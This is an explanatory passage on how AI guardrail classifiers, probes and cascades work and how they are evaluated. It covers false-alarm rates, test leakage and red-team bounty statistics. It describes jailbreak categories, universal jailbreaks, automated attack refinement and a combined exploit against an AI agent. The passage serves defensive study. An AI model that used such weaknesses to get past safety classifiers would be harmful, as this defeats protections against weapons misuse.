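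The system built by Sharma and colleagues starts from what they call a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language describing forbidden and permitted content. In their chemical-weapons example, the forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. They found the permitted half essential for keeping refusals down, since a classifier trained only on forbidden examples can easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

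The researchers then turned the constitution into training data using a language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a filter removed any accidental refusals. To vary the wording, the researchers translated and paraphrased these texts and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. Finally, they added a pool of harmless requests to limit false alarms.

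This method saves much of the work of labelling, because each text is labelled with the category used to prompt it. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate new data. However, the classifier learns only from text that another model could generate. More data, more kinds of rewriting and a larger classifier all generally improved robustness.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt and classified it once. The output classifier read only the reply, and after each token it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. Training penalized it at every token according to how far its estimate was from the label of the complete reply. The standard penalty is cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident correct estimate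 and large for a confident wrong one.

In use, the system stops a reply as soon as the estimate at any token crosses the threshold, and it can't reverse that decision. The highest estimate so far therefore matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues wanted to train the classifier on this running maximum, but found that training could become unstable because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. So they began training on the separate estimates for each token and gradually shifted to the maximum.

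About 14% of prompts sampled from the red-teaming programme succeeded against a model that relied on its own safety training. In an early version of the system, adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A later version with smaller classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A fault in the surrounding software temporarily undid some of this work. The classifier flagged the content in one tester's apparent universal jailbreak, but the software sent up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Anyone assessing a guardrail therefore has to test both its classifications and the mechanism that acts on them.

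### Judging the exchange

Using separate classifiers for the question and the reply causes errors that better training can't remove, because each classifier sees only half of the exchange. The reply "Number 14" is harmless if the customer asked which bus goes to the shop, but a breach if the customer asked which house in Mill Lane belongs to Mrs Shah. A classifier given only the reply has to score it the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. A classifier given only the question can't detect whether the assistant answered or refused.

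Cunningham and colleagues found attackers exploiting this gap through what they call reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. In both, the harm is hard to see in either the prompt or the reply alone. In January 2026, they published a defense called an exchange classifier as part of Constitutional Classifiers++. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens with the prompt still in context. It needed no special training because the team simply gave an ordinary input classifier the reply as well as the prompt.

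The logical argument for context is stronger than the measured evidence. Red teamers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per query as in the old one, but they found only two in all, so the true improvement could be quite a bit larger or smaller. The two systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

Llama Guard's template already requires the classifier to assess a reply together with its question. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this continuously while the model is replying. The system used about 50% more compute than its predecessor because a larger classifier now had to process the replies.

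### A probe that works on unfinished text

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe. At each token t it computes a score, and from the score a probability that the exchange is harmful:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t. W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability.

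A probe that acted on each z_t separately would be too jumpy for streamed text. One odd token could end a harmless reply. The team therefore trained the probe on the average score of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token scores +8 and the fifteen before it score −4 each. The +8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%, so the reply continues. If sixteen tokens in a row score +2, the average is +2 and the probability is 88%. The probe therefore responds more to a sustained signal than to a brief one. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

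Another difficulty is that each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Two conversations might open with the same question about gardening, and then one of them moves on to something dangerous. With an ordinary penalty at every token, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% chance of harm, because half of the conversations that start this way become harmful. But the opening itself is harmless, so stopping the reply there would be a mistake.

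Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the penalties:

L = Σ q_t × CE(y, p̄_t)

q_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty, y is the label of the exchange, and p̄_t is the probability that corresponds to the averaged score z̄_t. The sums run over all the scored tokens. The weights q_t add up to 1 and are computed with a softmax, which gives most of the weight to tokens where the probe's score is high. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor those tokens.

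For example, in a harmful exchange with only two scored positions, the probe gives −4 to the harmless opening and +3 to the harmful part that follows. The penalties are 4.02 for the opening and 0.05 for the harmful part, so with equal weights, training would push the probe almost entirely toward flagging the opening. Softmax gives the opening a weight of about 0.001, which reduces its weighted penalty to 0.004, so the probe can keep treating the opening as harmless.

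If the same scores came from an exchange that was harmless throughout, the +3 would be a false alarm. It would have 99.9% of the weight and a penalty of 3.05, so training would strongly push that score down. This is the right priority in a streaming system, where a single false alarm ends the reply.

The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe on about 7,000 recorded attacks, and combining them worked best. A window of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The weighted penalty outperformed the running-maximum method from 2025.

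### The cascade and its cost

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. The first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second. Because the second check makes the final decision, the first one's false alarms use extra computing time but don't bother users, so the operator can make the first check very sensitive.

Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers, the smaller about a third of the size of the larger. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe replaced the smaller one. The team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the probe's score with that of a text classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

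final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of 0 (Anthropic hasn't published the real one), the exchange would go ahead. The classifier can therefore outweigh a mild false alarm from the probe, but can't easily outweigh a strong one.

We can calculate the compute saved over one million exchanges by counting each run of the larger text classifier on one exchange as one unit.

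- The larger classifier on everything costs 1,000,000 units.
- The cascade of two text classifiers costs 1,000,000 × 1/3 for the small one. About 10% of exchanges go on to the large one, which adds 100,000. The total is about 433,000 units, 77% of it for the small classifier.
- The cascade with a probe costs almost nothing for the probe and 55,000 units for the 5.5% of exchanges that it escalates.

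The probe therefore makes the cascade about eight times cheaper, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. Their figures for all four systems take the cost of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, as 100:

| System | What reads the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One classifier for prompts and one for replies | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 |
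| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one for about 10% | 27.8 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A probe, then a text classifier for about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Based on the figures above, a cascade of two text classifiers would reduce the figure by a factor of about 2.3, but the reported factor is 5.4. Much of the rest came from a newer classifier and more efficient software.

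These numbers are relative to other guardrails, not to the model they protect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost of the final system at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This extra cost depends on the traffic and would double if the probe escalated 11% of exchanges instead of 5.5%.

A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage misses. If the probe failed to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges, the system would let through at least that 2%, however good the text classifier was. The probe therefore escalates far more exchanges than the system blocks. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000, and the system blocks about 500 of those.

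Other companies divide the work differently. OpenAI's first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, and a reasoning model then reviews anything on that topic. In Google's cascade, the probe clears cases that score below a lower threshold and flags those above a higher one, and a language model decides the cases in between. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

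### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Combining two classifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each classifier's score has a random error with variance s², and the two errors have correlation ρ, then averaging the scores gives an error with variance s²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes 35% of the variance when the correlation is 0.3, but only 5% when it is 0.9.

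Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly a probe and two text classifiers ranked recorded attacks. The two text classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger one. Combining the two text classifiers helped modestly, while the probe and the larger text classifier together did much better than either alone. That combination also outperformed the pair of text classifiers and took less compute to run.

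This is probably because the probe uses different information. Two text classifiers process the same words and are trained on similar data, so a disguise that defeats one will often defeat the other. The probe reads the protected model's activations. If that model can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, the decoded meaning must be present somewhere in those activations, even if a smaller classifier can't decode the request. The probe may still fail to detect that meaning.

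The team chose the best weighting for each pair of classifiers using the same attacks they tested it on, which usually inflates the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small. A bigger limitation is that recorded attacks can't adapt to the probe. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output, but Kramár and colleagues report that their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

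## Missed attacks and false alarms

The operator's choice of threshold for a guardrail classifier determines how many attacks get through and how many honest customers the guardrail turns away.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the shop tests its input classifier on 1,000 honest messages and 20 attempts to obtain another customer's address. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1. Attacks mostly score higher than honest messages, but the scores overlap. A customer who asks where the shop sent her sister's present might score 0.8 while a politely worded attack scores 0.6, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the customer.

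| Threshold | Attacks caught (of 20) | Honest messages blocked (of 1,000) | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 40 | 31% |

A lower threshold blocks everything the higher one did and usually more, so it can reduce missed attacks only by risking more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches two more attacks and blocks 30 more honest messages. This change is worthwhile only if a leaked address costs the shop more than 15 times as much as a wrongly blocked message. Attacks are rarer in real traffic, so a leak would have to cost far more than that.

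Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin.

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better classification and how much from a looser boundary.

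Some guardrails have no adjustable threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked a general-purpose language model to judge whether prompts were malicious. The model caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections, depending on the wording of the instruction. The wording that caught the most also wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. Rewording the instruction was in effect a crude substitute for adjusting a threshold.

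### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of harmful messages the guardrail catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. At a threshold of 0.7, the shop's classifier has a recall of 16/20, or 80%, and a precision of 16/26, or 62%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks, is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of attacks among the test messages. If the shop had used 1,000 attacks instead of 20 and caught the same 80%, precision would have been 800/810, or 99%, with the same classifier.

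In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages (recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe (precision). These figures and those for safe messages imply that about 23% of the test messages were unsafe. If only 1 message in 1,000 had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.5%.

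Recall depends on which harmful messages the testers choose, not on the number of harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats a model's own refusals as a detector. The refusals caught 64.8% of harmful prompts with altered surface wording, but only 4.7% of those framed as persuasion.

Someone also has to decide which messages count as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail classifier, reports that many of the classifier's apparent false positives were requests that the benchmark arguably should have labelled unsafe. A developer has an interest in finding such cases, but anyone can check the disputed labels.

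### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail with 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so just under 2% of its roughly 5,095 blocks are correct.

The general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. In the example, f is 50 times as large as π, so false alarms far outnumber correct blocks. Raising recall to 100% would still leave precision under 2%. To make half of all blocks correct, the service would have to cut f to about 1 in 105,000.

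*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misbehaviour by AI models, calls overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology. It counts a monitor as informative only if the monitor's precision is at least 70% and it misses at most 25% of bad cases. But the benchmark assumes that 8% of cases are bad, which is 8,000 times the share in the example above.

Blocking can be worthwhile even when precision is low. The guardrail stops 95 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. That may be a very good trade if the harm is a chemical weapon and a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model. But a single flag is weak evidence about the person who sent the request, and a service that closed accounts after one flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless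 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a chemistry teacher's chance would probably be higher.

Escalating flagged requests to a second classifier improves precision. Suppose the second classifier examines the 5,095 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 50 harmless requests remain flagged, so precision rises to 64%, but misses rise from 5 to about 10. The gain would be smaller if both classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

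The operator can also check fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If all 100 attacks were attempts to get a refund and only 1% of requests reached the refund tool, a guardrail on that tool would examine 100,000 requests. With the same error rates, it would catch 95 attacks and block about 50 honest requests, for a precision of 66%.

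Human review of all 5,095 flags would take about 255 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers would see about 53 false alarms for every real attack and might start to dismiss flags without reading them carefully. They would never see the five missed attacks, and finding one by sampling unflagged requests would take about two million reviews on average. Operators therefore tend to estimate recall from test attacks, even though they can measure refusals directly on live traffic.

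Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into ones to allow, monitor or block. Monitoring, the middle option, takes little of an honest user's time, but an attacker still gets an answer.

### Measuring refusals on real traffic

To set a threshold, an operator needs a large sample of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. They calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of these conversations by setting the threshold at the score that only 1 in 1,000 exceeds.

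Constitutional Classifiers++ ran on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail scores requests without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic. This refusal rate includes any correct flags, but when harmful requests are very rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate, so the result is good evidence that false alarms were rare. A shadow deployment can't show how users would react to being blocked, for instance by rewording their requests.

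The earlier system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, has two published refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.073% in their 2026 comparison. The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase of about 19 conversations was not statistically significant. The 2026 figure is the share of production traffic refused in the first week after deployment. It also comes from a newer implementation, with thresholds calibrated on WildChat and rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

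The new system's 0.05% refusal rate is therefore nearly eight times lower than one figure but only about a third lower than the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite the larger improvement in their text, but the smaller one is the fairer comparison because the methods were more alike. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system's main advantages were its lower compute use and its red-teaming results.

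A low overall false alarm rate can also hide a higher rate on particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

Calibration can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines cases where an operator updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. It counts the guardrail as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. A fall can be a problem because it can mean that all the scores have dropped, including those of attacks.

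### Comparing guardrail models

Published results often leave out false alarms. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's comparison of prompt-injection detectors, found that F1 and recall were the most commonly reported measures and the false-positive rate was the least common.

*TRACE* compares 18 guardrail models on a set of prompts, 57% of them unsafe. F1 scores for judging prompts ranged from 39.9% for the first Llama Guard to 91.2% for PolyGuard-8B. The newer Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5%, below the 73.1% of the larger version of Llama Guard 3. Most of the models scored highest when judging prompts and lowest when judging a model's written-out reasoning.

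PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. On the service with ten million requests, it would block more than 900,000 harmless ones. This rate is not entirely comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because *TRACE* covers nine broad categories of risk and Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon. But an operator who wants one guardrail for every kind of harm can't expect a refusal rate as low as Anthropic's.

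In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Guardrail model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed (both sets) |
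|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed nearly all harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. If these rates had been the same on both sets, it would have scored about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, very close to its actual scores. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 86% and 83%, so the mix explains only about 3 points of its 57-point drop.

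Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for its small drop of 6.5 points. That advice is doubtful on its own, because a guardrail that flagged everything would score 93% on the new prompts, and the two models with the smallest drops wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts should be flagged. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), and many policies would allow it.

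Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of prompt injections hidden in outside material. Deepset's prompt-injection detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Test-set leakage

Qwen3Guard's large drop may be due partly to leakage, which happens when a classifier learns something about the test during training. In the simplest case, the training data contains the test prompts, so the classifier can memorise the answers. Young suspects leakage but can't prove it, because the new prompts also differed in style. *Gate AI* argues that public prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of the language models underlying modern detectors.

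Leakage can also happen even when no prompt appears twice. Developers often pool several datasets and split them at random into training and test data. Suppose every harmless example comes from office emails and every attack comes from a website where people share jailbreaks. A classifier that learns to recognise the layout of an email will do very well on the test without learning anything about attacks. It may then let through an attack that arrives in an email.

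Fomin measured this effect with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. A standard test split the pooled data at random. A stricter test trained the classifier on 17 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. For a probe on one of Meta's Llama models, AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, fell from 0.996 in the standard test to 0.912 in the stricter one. The probe therefore ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of attacks and harmless prompts wrongly in the standard test and about 88 in 1,000 in the stricter one. On three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

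A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contained exploitable clues to their source. But removing the most suspicious features barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that those features caused the gap. The stricter test uses existing attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) reports a similar fall for a small detector. One version had an F1 score of 0.87 on 50 prompts that its developers had generated with a language model, with some acknowledged leakage. On 200 prompts from a separate public benchmark, it scored 0.667. A detector that flags every prompt would get the same score on a test where half the prompts are harmful.

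Leakage doesn't always change the result much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the training data for another guardrail model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, overlapped with one category of attacks in a public test. Removing the whole category lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784. Even this small drop may be partly because the category was easy, not only because answers had leaked.

The shop could avoid much of the problem by writing its own test messages after choosing a classifier and keeping them private. If it wrote 300 attacks and the classifier caught about 80% of them, the shop would know the recall on attacks of that kind to within about 5 percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate would take a much larger sample, but the shop already has one in its ordinary customer messages.

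## Red teaming and what it can show

The shop's 300 private attacks stay the same however the classifier responds. A real attacker who is refused tries something else, and so does a red team. Anthropic has published detailed records of red-team tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How the test works

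Cunningham and colleagues gave outside participants access to a guarded model and eight forbidden questions. Each participant looked for a single prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight, then submitted the results with an estimate of the hours spent. The bounty rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the campaign.

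To grade the answers, the team first put the same questions to a model without safeguards. Language models turned its replies into a rubric for each question, listing the key information a detailed answer would contain. They then checked each submitted answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. For example, if the unguarded model met 20 criteria, a jailbroken answer had to meet at least 10.

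The comparison matters because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A test that counted every non-refusal as a success would overstate what attackers gain. The halfway threshold is still a choice, though, and an answer with 45% of the detail might be useful to someone.

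Automated graders also make mistakes. A similar grader in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Sharma and colleagues estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Successful attacks are so rare that even a few wrong marks could matter.

A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. A "universal jailbreak" generally only has to work on most questions in a domain, but when Cunningham and colleagues report their main result, that nobody found one against the final system, they mean an attack that gets answers to all eight. Someone found an attack on that system that got answers to six or seven, which would probably count as universal under the general definition.

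### The counts

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

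Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last of these, the production system. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Thirteen vulnerabilities against one looks like a large improvement, but the production system also faced far fewer queries. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 13 × 198/695, or about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is:

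P(0 or 1) = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the old one would therefore have done this well about 12% of the time. The improvement is suggestive, but researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out luck. The calculation also treats the old rate as exactly known, but it was estimated from only 13 events. Accounting for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%.

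The evidence is better for the change shared by all three newer systems, which evaluate a reply together with its question. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur 4% to 5% of the time.

None of these figures accounts for changes in the test itself. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice, which probably made attacks easier to develop. Anthropic also raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes. Participants no longer had to spend credits to send a query, so the number of queries may measure something slightly different. The guarded model also changed.

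### What zero universal jailbreaks means

The calculation behind the shop's 3,000 leak-free conversations also works here. Setting the chance of no success in n attempts to 5% gives the highest success rate p that a count of zero leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 198,000 independent attempts all fail, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.5 in 100,000 attempts, at 95% confidence.

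That rate is low, but the earlier system's was lower. In 695,000 queries, four attacks got it to answer all eight questions, or about 0.6 per 100,000. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such attacks on average and none about 32% of the time. So the absence of a universal jailbreak, the result people are most likely to quote, is weaker evidence of progress than the count of high-risk vulnerabilities.

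### Attempts are not independent, and attackers differ

Both calculations assume that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed. The 1,736 hours average about 32 seconds per query, so most queries must have been small steps in a longer search. A participant who gets half an answer changes a few words and sends the prompt again. Successes then come in clusters, because someone who has found one attack that works can often find variations on it.

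The paper does not give the number of people who found the 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier system. If only four people had found them all, then without any improvement, about 1.1 people would be expected to succeed in a campaign of 198,000 queries. The chance of at most one person succeeding would be 68%, so the result would be almost no evidence of improvement.

Counting people is often more sensible than counting queries. Before the public challenge, 183 participants, offered a reward of up to $15,000, had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of similar participants who would find one. The challenge then drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on an updated version. At that rate, five or six of them might have succeeded. Four got through all eight questions, and Sharma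 and colleagues judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

The bound survived, but anyone who had taken the first result to mean that nobody could break the system would have been wrong within weeks. This may be partly because the updated version refused fewer harmless requests than the prototype, and because the questions had changed. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and all four successes came in the last two, so if the challenge had ended on the Friday, Anthropic could have again reported that nobody succeeded.

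The assumption that future attackers will resemble past ones is harder to fix. Results from a bounty programme support conclusions only about people like its participants, who heard about the programme, had time for it and preferred the reward to whatever else they could do with a jailbreak. For the two-stage cascade, zero universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries gives an upper bound of about 0.5 per 100,000, a third of the bound for the production system. Yet the experts outside the programme broke the cascade. The bound may have been accurate for the participants, but the experts had other skills and tools, and no number of further queries from the participants would have shown what the experts could do.

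Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed sets of prompts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also reports this pattern.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the safeguards of leading AI companies under voluntary agreements. Their teams include national security specialists, and the companies give them access that ordinary attackers lack.

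Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes that access. Testers received prototypes of the classifiers before release and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. They also had design documents, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed content policy and the classifiers' scores. A score is far more informative than a refusal, because testers can use it to see whether a change to the prompt helped even when the guardrail still blocks the prompt.

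The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic could patch some weaknesses individually, but it restructured the safeguards after one jailbreak exposed a flaw in their design. The testers also built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, and used one of these systems to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal jailbreak.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access from May 2025 to test ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), testers could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring model and switch off individual protections, and OpenAI suspended its usual account bans for them. UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others concerned gaps in the product's configuration that could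 let harmful material in or out unchecked.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, was closer to conventional security testing. The team found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A red team that tested only the model or only the software would probably have missed the combined attack.

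UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across biological misuse requests on the older model, while experts needed more than seven hours for the newer one and had to develop a new attack.

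The comparison covers only two models, too few to establish a trend, and comes from the best-defended subject, biological misuse. UK AISI found much more limited progress in other subjects and in models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove those models' safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies attributes the longer times to investment in engineering.

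The published results from 2026 mostly concern cyber misuse. In April, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks involving tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI's other outside testers found that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had confirmed, which is useful evidence about those jailbreaks only.

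UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. Safeguards may still have kept improving after 2025. The seven-hour attack concerned biology, where a guardrail has fewer legitimate uses to allow, and testers' methods have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

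### Security as a price

OpenAI no longer aims to rule out universal jailbreaks. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says that some probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and that its goal is to make them take considerable time and effort to find. FAR.AI's leaderboard likewise estimates what an attack costs. Finding a jailbreak does not disprove a claim of this kind if it took enough time and effort to find.

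If 1,736 hours of work in the bounty program produced no attack that answered all eight questions, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that people like the participants would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. At $50 an hour, that is about $29,000, a little below the top reward.

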